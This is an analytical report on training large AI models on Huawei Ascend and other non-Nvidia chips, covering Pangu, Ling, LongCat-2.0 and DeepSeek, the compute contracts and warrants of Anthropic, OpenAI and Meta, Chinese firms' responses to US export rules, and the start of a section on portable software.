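Huawei also trains models on chips it designs, and in 2025 it described two large models with similar names. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) covers a dense model, which uses all 135 billion of its weights for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reported an MFU of more than 50%. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip had a peak of 350 teraFLOPS, the run would have lasted about 86 days at an MFU of 50%.

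One difficulty was loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. A bad spike can force engineers to return to an earlier saved version and repeat days of work. Huawei changed how the model rescales the numbers passed between its layers, basing the adjustment on the number of layers, and reported that this eliminated the spikes.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes the other model, a mixture of experts with 718 billion weights. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at an MFU of 30.0%. Utilisation is usually lower for this kind of model because of the traffic between experts. Much of the engineering went into reducing that traffic and the memory used by intermediate results.

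Huawei also chose the model's shape to suit the hardware by simulating how fast different designs would run on Ascends, which avoided many expensive trials. A developer that moves an existing model to Ascend can't choose the shape this way, so it may get an MFU below 30%. An MFU measured while a run is going well also excludes time lost to failures.

### Ant Group's Ling models

Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, used whatever chips it could get. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 28.8 billion of its 290 billion weights per token. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens with five hardware configurations, which the paper identifies only by letter. Bloomberg reported in March 2025, citing unnamed people, that Ant had used chips from Alibaba and Huawei.

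Moving a model between types of chip exposed small numerical differences that could build up during training. Before trusting a new platform, the engineers compared single operations, then larger parts of the model. They also monitored how long operations took to find slow or faulty machines, and skipped or retried steps that caused abnormal jumps in the loss. To reduce waiting, they developed loose coupling between groups of chips, similar to that in Di-PS.

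The paper's main cost claim is that training on a trillion tokens would cost about 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on lower-specification ones, a saving of 20%. This depends on assumed hourly prices of 27.5 yuan for a chip with the specifications of an H800, which has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOPS, and 7 yuan for one of the cheaper chips, which has a peak of 370. Per unit of peak speed, the cheaper chip costs 32% less. If Ant used only that chip for its lower estimate, the two costs imply an MFU of about 18%, compared with 21% on the better chip. The lower utilisation would reduce the saving from 32% to about 20%.

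A 20% fall in the price of the better chip would eliminate the rest of the saving. The saving therefore depends on chip prices in China in early 2025, and it does not include the salaries of the engineers who got several kinds of chip to work.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

On 30 June 2026, Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses about 48 billion of them on an average token. According to its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, both pre-training and large-scale deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a large group of them joined by fast links. Meituan's launch post, quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, gives the number of chips as "over 50K".

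Meituan does not say who made the chips. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, says they were Huawei Ascends but identifies no source. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, says they are widely inferred to be Ascend 910Cs.

The technical details support that inference. Meituan mentions HCCL, Huawei's communication library. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary by a browser company, says each superpod has up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also has 48 servers, with eight 910Cs in each.

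According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*, each chip in Meituan's cluster has less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an H800, but an Ascend 910C has 128. Meituan is probably counting each of the 910C's two 64-gigabyte dies as a separate chip. If so, the cluster had about 25,000 910Cs, the equivalent of 65 CloudMatrix systems.

#### Fitting the model into memory

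LongCat-2.0's weights alone take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, enough to fill fifty 64-gigabyte chips. Training also needs memory for the proposed changes to the weights and for the optimiser, the method that turns those changes into new weights. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, while Muon, which Meituan used, keeps one. With typical number formats, using Muon reduces the total from about 16 bytes per weight to 12. LongCat-2.0 would then need about 19 terabytes, or 300 chips, not counting intermediate results.

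Meituan also saved memory by splitting the optimiser's data among the copies of the model, and by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. When a chip still ran out of memory, the system automatically moved data off it. Padding tokens, which extend short texts to a standard length, went to experts that do no calculation.

The engineers used data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, as in the mixed-vendor experiments, and three other ways of dividing the work.

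| Method | What each chip gets | Why this model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | The experts contain most of the 1.6 trillion weights |
| Context parallelism | Part of one long text | A text of a million tokens produces too much data for one chip |
| Embedding parallelism | Part of a table that represents short sequences of tokens | The table has 135 billion weights, or 270 gigabytes at 16 bits |

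Meituan extended context parallelism to more than 512 parts, so each part of a million-token text was at most about 2,000 tokens long. Dividing the work this way produces a lot of traffic between chips. Every machine in a superpod has a fast connection to the others, while traffic between superpods uses a form of Ethernet. Tabbit reports that the superpods increased pre-training speed by about 30%.

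#### Protecting the run from errors

Meituan wrote its own deterministic operations, which always give the same result for the same input, so engineers can repeat a step and treat any difference in the result as a fault. The company also checked for flipped bits, which are single binary digits that change by accident.

To reduce rounding errors, the system adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 numbers, each goes through only 10 rounded additions, whereas adding them one after another would put the first number through 1,023.

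When a link failed, the system could identify the fault, redirect traffic and recover by itself. It reused the repaired link only after a stress test. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says such measures cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. The report does not give the original rate, so readers cannot tell how many failures remained.

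Meituan had used some of these methods before. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes deterministic calculation and checks for silent corruption in the previous model's training, which covered more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Meituan also says that LongCat-2.0's pre-training had no rollbacks and no "irrecoverable loss spikes", though there may have been spikes from which the model recovered. The claim covers only the final run, and 数智前线 reports that the team had been working with Chinese chips since 2023.

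#### How long the run took

The model card gives more than 35 trillion tokens, so the training took about:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

DoNews reports "over 30T" tokens of training data, which could lower the estimate to about 8.6 × 10²⁴. The rule of thumb also leaves out some attention calculations, which become large for very long texts.

The table shows how long 50,000 chips would take to perform 10²⁵ operations. The middle column applies if Meituan counted dies, each with 376 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, and the last column applies if it counted whole 910Cs.

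| MFU | 50,000 dies | 50,000 whole 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 days | 31 days |
| 18% | 34 days | 17 days |
| 30% | 21 days | 10 days |

Meituan says training took more than a month. DoNews reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. The two statements agree well and together imply an MFU of about 18% if Meituan counted dies, or 9% if it counted whole chips.

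Both figures are below the 30% Huawei reported on a much smaller cluster. Meituan reports a 1.5-fold improvement in MFU but not the MFU itself. If that improvement brought it to 18%, it started at about 12%.

The version of the model card that said the weights were "coming soon" gives the size of the run as "millions of accelerator-hours", but i-SCOOP gives it as millions of accelerator-days. Fifty thousand chips running for 35 days is 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours, so Meituan probably meant days.

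### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer of open models, and accounts of its use of Huawei's chips are often too broad. The reports cover different stages and vary a lot in quality.

| Date | Stage | What happened or was planned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Training of R2 | A failed attempt on Ascend | Unnamed people, in the press |
| April 2026 | Inference with V4 | Support for Ascend, after training on Nvidia | Press reports |
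| June 2026 | Post-training of V4 | A run by a Huawei-led team on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | The Shenzhen government |
| September 2026 | Software | Joint work on a system of 128 Ascend 950s | DeepSeek's own statement |
| November 2026 | Pre-training of V5 | A plan to use the Ascend 950 | Unnamed industry sources |

According to the Financial Times's sources, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company had persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It then used Nvidia chips for training and Ascends for inference. DeepSeek has not published its own account, so it isn't clear whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused the failure.

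DeepSeek seems to have divided the work the same way for V4. 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek kept V4's training on Nvidia hardware and CUDA but adapted inference to Ascend. The outlet suggests that DeepSeek prioritized the model's quality and speed of development, and already had a lot of software for Nvidia's chips.

In June 2026 a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained the 1.6-trillion-weight version of DeepSeek's V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, changing all the model's weights, which is much harder than training a small add-on. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government. The claim is plausible because a thousand Ascend 910Cs have 128 terabytes of memory in total, and even with the Adam optimizer the model needs only about 26 terabytes, not counting intermediate results.

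A post-training run is still much weaker evidence than a pre-training run. GMT8 Press, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reports that V4 and LongCat-2.0 have about the same number of total and active weights. If so, a thousand 910Cs at an MFU of 20% could process a billion tokens of post-training data in about half an hour. The 35 trillion tokens of LongCat-2.0's pre-training would take the same chips more than two years. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chip makers were doing well in inference but still struggling with training.

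The September work was DeepSeek's clearest public commitment to Huawei. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei gave it "full support". The two firms improved calculation and communication on the 128-chip system, but this was software development, not a full training run.

DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, puts the training in 2027. There is no public evidence yet that DeepSeek has started.

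The Ascend 950 removes one obstacle to training DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Ascend 910C doesn't support. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, lists that format among the Ascend 950's features and says the 950DT is meant for training as well as decode.

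DeepSeek may also have enough chips. If the 16,000 accelerators mentioned in the leaked transcript were all 950DTs, and DeepSeek used 20% of their 8-bit peak, a run the size of LongCat-2.0's would take about 36 days. After the earlier failure, it is unclear whether DeepSeek can keep that many new chips working together for five weeks.

### Feasibility

Large models can very probably be pre-trained on Ascends. Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra and another company's LongCat-2.0 were both reported to have been trained on them, and each took about 10²⁵ operations by the same estimate. Other Chinese firms have made similar claims. According to 数智前线, the speech-technology company iFlytek has trained its Spark models on Ascends, and Baidu trained Ernie 5.1 on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. The same article reports that the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads and a Beijing research institute trained a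 robotics model with 8 billion weights on about 1,000 Moore Threads chips.

Most of these developers either make the chip or have worked closely with its maker for years. Close cooperation doesn't guarantee success, since DeepSeek had Huawei's help and reportedly failed in 2025. Companies rarely announce failed runs, which makes these attempts look more successful in published reports than they are on average.

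These runs also do not show that Ascends can support the largest training runs. At an MFU of 40%, a 90-day run on 200,000 H100s, a system the size of xAI's Colossus, would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 60 times as many as LongCat-2.0's training took.

### Cost

Meituan has not published what LongCat-2.0 cost. Its chips evidently did much less work per hour than DeepSeek's H800s. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3's pre-training, 10²⁵ operations would take about 8.2 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. Meituan needed about 42 million chip-hours. To match $16 million, each chip would have to cost about 39 cents an hour, or 78 cents for a whole 910C if Meituan counted each of its two dies as a chip. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek gained speed from 8-bit arithmetic and the models differ.

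Electricity makes only a small difference. If the cluster had 25,000 910Cs and used as much power per chip as CloudMatrix, it consumed about 30 gigawatt-hours in 35 days. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2.4 million.

Engineering could cost far more. 数智前线 reports that Huawei committed several hundred people to its project with iFlytek, and that more than 1,000 engineers worked at iFlytek's headquarters at the peak. Five hundred engineers at $100,000 a year would cost $50 million, three times the H800 bill for a model like LongCat-2.0. Developers can reuse much of this work in later runs, so the first model on a new chip is the most expensive. Ant's estimated 20% saving is the only published comparison among these runs that favours the cheaper chips, and it excludes engineering costs.

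### Model quality

Training without Nvidia's chips does not seem to have prevented LongCat-2.0 from getting good test scores, though those scores also depend on the model's data and design. Meituan reports a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real programming tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that LongCat-2.0 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It also trailed some leading models on tests of following instructions and scientific knowledge.

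The lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, twice the difference between the two models. Meituan also ran the tests itself. i-SCOOP reports that the preview version handled about 10 trillion tokens a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and this heavy use offers some independent support. But Tabbit notes that the preview was free, and many developers may have chosen it for that reason.

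Huawei claims that its Pangu models achieve results comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, a few months before Huawei's papers. Training the same model on the same data, once on Ascends and once on Nvidia GPUs, would be a cleaner test of the hardware, but none of these companies has published that comparison for a full run. The closest pair is LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4, which are about the same size and were reportedly trained on different makes of chip, but their training data and methods differ too much to isolate the effect of the chips.

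## What buyers have done: contracts and deployments

Ant Group and Meituan trained models on the chips they could get. The largest American developers have far more choice, yet since 2025 they have signed contracts with several chip designers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also use several makes of chip, partly because the American or Chinese government has blocked their first choice.

Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and had to publish many of its contracts. Most of the information about the Chinese companies comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

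### Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic described a strategy based on three makes of chip: Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In July 2026 it added a fourth, AMD's GPUs, in a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). The size of contracts this large is usually given in electrical power.

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on the first three makes, and said in April 2026 that Amazon was still its main training partner. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reports that Project Rainier, Amazon's cluster in Indiana, had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips when it opened, and that Anthropic expected to use more than a million by the end of 2025. Google's October 2025 agreement offered Anthropic up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity arriving in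 2026, according to Sina's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026).

Anthropic probably added so many suppliers in 2026 mainly because it needed more computing capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company. In May it rented Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* notes that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for most subscription plans. This is good evidence that the rented chips were working.

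The table lists the commitments in a September 2026 draft prospectus, mainly as Reuters described them in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft rows list the main chips in each partnership, but the contracts may also cover other services.

| Partner | Main chips | Expected spending | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion | Leases that neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
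| Google | TPUs | $111.1 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | Trainium | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $84.5 billion, through 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Cancellable only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
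| AMD | AMD GPUs | More than $20 billion | AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock |

Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, about 80% of the total. Around two-thirds of that is for Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, so Anthropic's firm commitments are much less diverse than its list of suppliers. Anthropic can give up the GPUs from xAI fairly quickly if demand falls, but it could also lose them quickly if xAI has the same right to cancel.

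Some of these minimums later rose. The November version of the prospectus lists $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The table leaves out up to $86 billion that Anthropic had already agreed to spend on Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi).

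### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's announcements are larger but less firm. In September and October 2025 it announced at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's and 10 gigawatts of a chip it is designing with Broadcom. These total 26 gigawatts, nearly half of what Everlyn and colleagues projected for all US data centres at the end of 2026.

Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI was a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the companies were replacing that plan with a $30 billion investment. OpenAI and Broadcom scheduled their first racks for the second half of 2026 and the last for the end of 2029.

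OpenAI has also committed $20 billion to Cerebras, whose processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer. The processor's very fast on-chip memory suits decode. OpenAI's first model on Cerebras, released in February 2026, was a coding model designed for quick replies.

Meta also started with inference. It used its own MTIA chip to rank posts and advertisements, and AMD said in late 2024 that Meta was serving its largest Llama model entirely on AMD GPUs. Meta has since made much larger purchases while continuing to buy from Nvidia. In February 2026, Nvidia announced that it would supply Meta with millions of GPUs over several years. The same month, Meta agreed to buy up to $60 billion of AMD's chips over five years, and The Information reported that Meta would rent TPUs from Google.

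AMD's shipments to OpenAI and Meta were beginning to increase in the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026, according to *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

### What the contracts commit each side to

In a contract with a minimum purchase, the buyer pays for a set amount of capacity even if it uses less. Suppose a developer owes a cloud company $10 billion a year but needs only $7 billion of capacity. Moving $2 billion of work to a cheaper supplier would save it nothing, because it would still owe the $10 billion. The developer can bargain before it signs, but afterwards a second source can save it money only on work above the minimum.

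Anthropic's September minimums for Google and Amazon average about $26 billion a year combined. Its entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, a rate of about $18 billion a year. Anthropic is betting on continued growth, and if that growth stops, it will have more capacity than it needs from both suppliers. Sean notes that the money is due only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, which gives Anthropic some protection against delays.

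AMD gave buyers a discount in the form of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI and Meta can each buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece. The rights take effect in stages as the companies buy more chips. According to finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026), AMD's shares must also reach $600 before either company can claim its last batch of shares. The Reuters report says Meta's warrant has no price condition, but Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* attributes the $600 condition to AMD's own announcement, which is probably the better source.

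Meta's full warrant would be worth about $86 billion at $540 a share, roughly AMD's price in November 2026. That is more than Meta will pay for the chips, which Reuters puts at up to $60 billion. When AMD announced the OpenAI deal in 2025, its shares traded near $165, and a warrant of the same size would have been worth $26 billion. AMD's shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares would reduce their stake in the company.

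Warrants can also make it harder for a buyer to leave its second source. If its warrant vested evenly over 6 gigawatts, OpenAI would receive shares worth about $14 billion at the November price for each gigawatt. Nvidia would have to offer a better chip or a very large discount to win that order back.

Cerebras has given OpenAI similar warrants, and Qualcomm has given some to Amazon. The firms issuing warrants are all trying to take business from Nvidia, which, as Reuters notes, still sells every AI chip it can make. Nvidia supports its buyers in other ways. De Andres (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* that Nvidia has invested in Lambda, supplies Lambda's chips and holds the lease on the Texas data centre from which Lambda will serve Anthropic.

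Broadcom lends money to Anthropic, its customer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can pay rent on Broadcom's chips with up to $42 billion in debt notes. The usual interest rate is 9% a year, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of $1.56 billion. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, new notes carry 13% interest, and the same $1 billion would become $1.90 billion. Broadcom could then also convert notes into Anthropic shares at 85% of their market price. Anthropic needs less cash at first, but the debt becomes more expensive when its business is doing badly.

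Broadcom also takes on some of the risk that Anthropic won't pay. In a separate $63 billion deal, banks and investors will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

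Such guarantees matter more for TPUs than for Nvidia GPUs. A credit-rating analyst told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else because fewer companies use them. A chip that only OpenAI uses would presumably be even harder to lease.

Buyers sometimes pay before they receive anything. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that an unnamed cloud company promised a Texas developer a $200 million advance, partly to connect a site to electricity, before signing a lease. Prepayment can secure a place in the queue, but the buyer then depends on the supplier to finish the work. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay the full price of H200s in advance. Those customers would have carried the risk that officials would block delivery.

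Joint design is the most expensive way to reduce dependence on Nvidia. OpenAI can tailor its Broadcom chip to its own models and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it relies on Broadcom's engineers and has to write much of the software itself. Anthropic works closely with Amazon on Trainium. Its co-founder Tom Brown told Semafor in 2025 that designing for more than one chip was "a huge cost", though mostly upfront.

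Anthropic is also trying to reduce its dependence on the large cloud companies. Amazon and Google both invest in it, sell it computing power, resell Claude and build competing models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company will lease its own capacity while partners provide the land, electricity and daily operation. Anthropic will then not have to rent that capacity from a cloud company. But if the chips are TPUs, it will still depend on Google's designs, and it will owe more to Broadcom and the lenders.

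### Announced gigawatts and working chips

TensorWave, the first specialist AI cloud company publicly named in OpenAI's AMD programme, agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips for six years. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports that the company had only 35 megawatts installed at the time. OpenAI should get the first of the new chips in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, so TensorWave has little more than a year to grow about thirteenfold. Shortly before the announcement, TensorWave's plan to lease up to 650 megawatts at a Texas site collapsed because the two sides missed a deadline.

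An "up to" figure can also be much larger than the firm order, with the rest optional. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic is for up to 5 gigawatts over ten years, with a minimum of $110 billion. Nscale will charge $45 billion for 460 megawatts over six years, or about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. Even at half that price, the $110 billion minimum would pay for less than 1.5 gigawatts for ten years. Trainium may be cheaper still, and Anthropic may spend far more than the minimum, but most of the 5 gigawatts is probably optional.

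Adding up announcements can also count the same chips more than once. TensorWave describes its 457 megawatts as about 8% of AMD's 6 gigawatts for OpenAI, so the two figures probably overlap. Sources sometimes disagree on the size of a single deal. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 gigawatts for Anthropic's next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, while the investment firm Inter Capital gives about 3.5. The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on how much power each chip needs. Google's offer of a million TPUs in roughly a gigawatt implies about one kilowatt each, but at two kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power only 500,000.

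By late 2026, Anthropic was using large numbers of Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and AMD had begun deliveries to OpenAI and Meta. Much of the rest was still under construction. The Broadcom equipment in Anthropic's $63 billion deal is due from 2027, and De Andres describes the data centres for Lambda and Nscale as still in development.

### Moving work between makes

Owning several makes of chip helps in a shortage only if jobs can move between them. Anthropic has developed software that distributes work among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and it told investors that this lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. This is the best public evidence from these six companies that jobs can move between makes. But the software may only assign new jobs to chips, which is much easier than moving a training run already under way. Anthropic's service faults in 2025 also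 showed that it has to check each model separately on each make of chip.

Portable software lets a developer move work to other chips only if those chips have spare capacity. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, 40 of them from TPUs, and all its chips are busy 90% of the time. If the TPUs fail, 36 units of work have to move, but the remaining chips have only 6 units to spare. The developer can move a sixth of the work and must stop the rest, or stop other work to make room for it.

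Anthropic could pause research to free up chips for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. If the bill roughly reflects how Anthropic uses its chips, it could lose 40% of its capacity and still serve everyone by pausing research. Its mixed fleet therefore protects its current products much better than the schedule for its next model.

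### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Until November 2026, the big Chinese companies divided their work mainly by location, training large models on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly using domestic chips for inference at home. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that both companies were leasing data centres in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators. Offshore training had grown steadily since the US restricted the H20 in April 2025.

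Chinese law doesn't let companies send sensitive data abroad, so they had to train customised models in China, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*.

The Chinese government also pushed them to make this division. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 because it feared that the US would cut off supplies. Chinese regulators then barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the US later required Chinese buyers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. By May 2026 Nvidia had received orders for the H200 but delivered none.

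All three companies ordered AI chips from Huawei, which expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Most wanted the Ascend 950PR, which is mainly for inference. Starting with inference made technical sense because an inference service can run as many separate copies. A failed server then interrupts only some answers, whereas a failure during training can stop thousands of chips.

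Each company also has a domestic source besides Huawei. The table lists their arrangements and the changes Reuters reported in early December 2026 in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, published in The Straits Times.

| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own or affiliated chips | Its own designs | T-Head, its chip unit | Enflame, a chip maker it backs |
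| Other domestic suppliers | Huawei and Cambricon | Huawei | Huawei, its largest domestic supplier |
| Nvidia budget for 2027 before the rule | Not reported | Larger than Tencent's, for overseas spending | At least 30 billion yuan |
| Planned change | Move part of the budget and spend more on its own chips | Move part of the budget and spend more on T-Head | Move up to half of the budget, possibly with more for Enflame |

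### After the November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access threatened the main place where these companies trained their largest models. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays to its next models. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China. According to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that the cloud company Aolani would rent to ByteDance.

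By early December, the companies had not decided how much money to move, because they didn't know how strictly the US would enforce the rule. Tencent would move most of its Nvidia budget if it lost access completely. It apparently still regards domestic chips as the second choice.

Domestic suppliers may not be able to fill the orders. Half of Tencent's planned Nvidia spending is 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. If Alibaba moved the same amount to domestic chips, the two companies would need about $4.5 billion of extra supply, more than a third of what Huawei expected to earn from AI processors in 2026. Huawei's planned production of the 950PR was already too small to meet demand, and the chip is a poor substitute for an Nvidia GPU in training.

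The same US rule also made some substitutes scarcer. Reuters reports that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers after the new restrictions on foundries. A Chinese buyer with a domestic designer as its second source could therefore lose access to Nvidia's chips and that designer's chips at once. Huawei is less exposed to this risk because SMIC makes its chips in China.

Another response is to buy less computing power. Three sources told Reuters that they expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and a source expected Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Other companies are looking for data centres in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious connection to China. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that this would be risky and that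 large enough clusters would be hard to find.

### Do American and Chinese buyers have different motives?

Broadly, American companies add suppliers to get more chips at better prices, while Chinese companies also do it to insure against losing legal access. AMD's warrants are a discount for buying in volume, and Anthropic's rush for capacity followed a surge in demand. None of the American buyers covered here has had to move work to another make of chip because a government banned the first one.

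But American companies also use multiple suppliers to protect themselves. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if outside suppliers cut its computing power or raised the price. Three of those suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell competing models. Anthropic is protecting itself against their commercial decisions, whereas Tencent has to worry about decisions by the US and Chinese governments. There is little evidence that additional suppliers have lowered prices. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out what it pays for each group of chips, so outsiders can't compare it with the price of equivalent Nvidia capacity.

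Chinese companies' motives were mixed too. Alibaba has worked on using several makes of chip in one cloud since 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firms mixing different GPUs inside individual AI servers*. That was a year before the first broad US controls on AI chips, so commercial reasons probably played a part, although Washington had already restricted Huawei. ByteDance's large Nvidia purchases in 2025 were another kind of insurance, since a company that expects a ban can stockpile the chips it prefers. Chinese regulators also ordered some of the move to domestic chips.

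## Standards and portable software: can chips become interchangeable?

A buyer that adds another make of chip has to adapt its software and often its data centre, because AI accelerators share interfaces at only some layers.

| Layer | What different makes share | What usually changes with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch or JAX | A few lines |
| Kernels | Triton, where the chip maker supports it | Tuning, and often the whole method |
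| Serving software | vLLM | Attention kernels and settings |
| Links between chips | Ethernet between racks | The fastest links and their switches |
| Racks and power | Some open rack designs | Cooling, power supply and floor plan |

### Model code

PyTorch runs a model on another chip through a back end, a package of code that usually comes from the chip maker. It works in four steps:

1. The model code asks for an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on data labelled with the device that holds them.
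2. PyTorch looks up the operation and the label in a table.
3. It calls the function that the chip maker has registered there.
4. That function starts a kernel on the chip.

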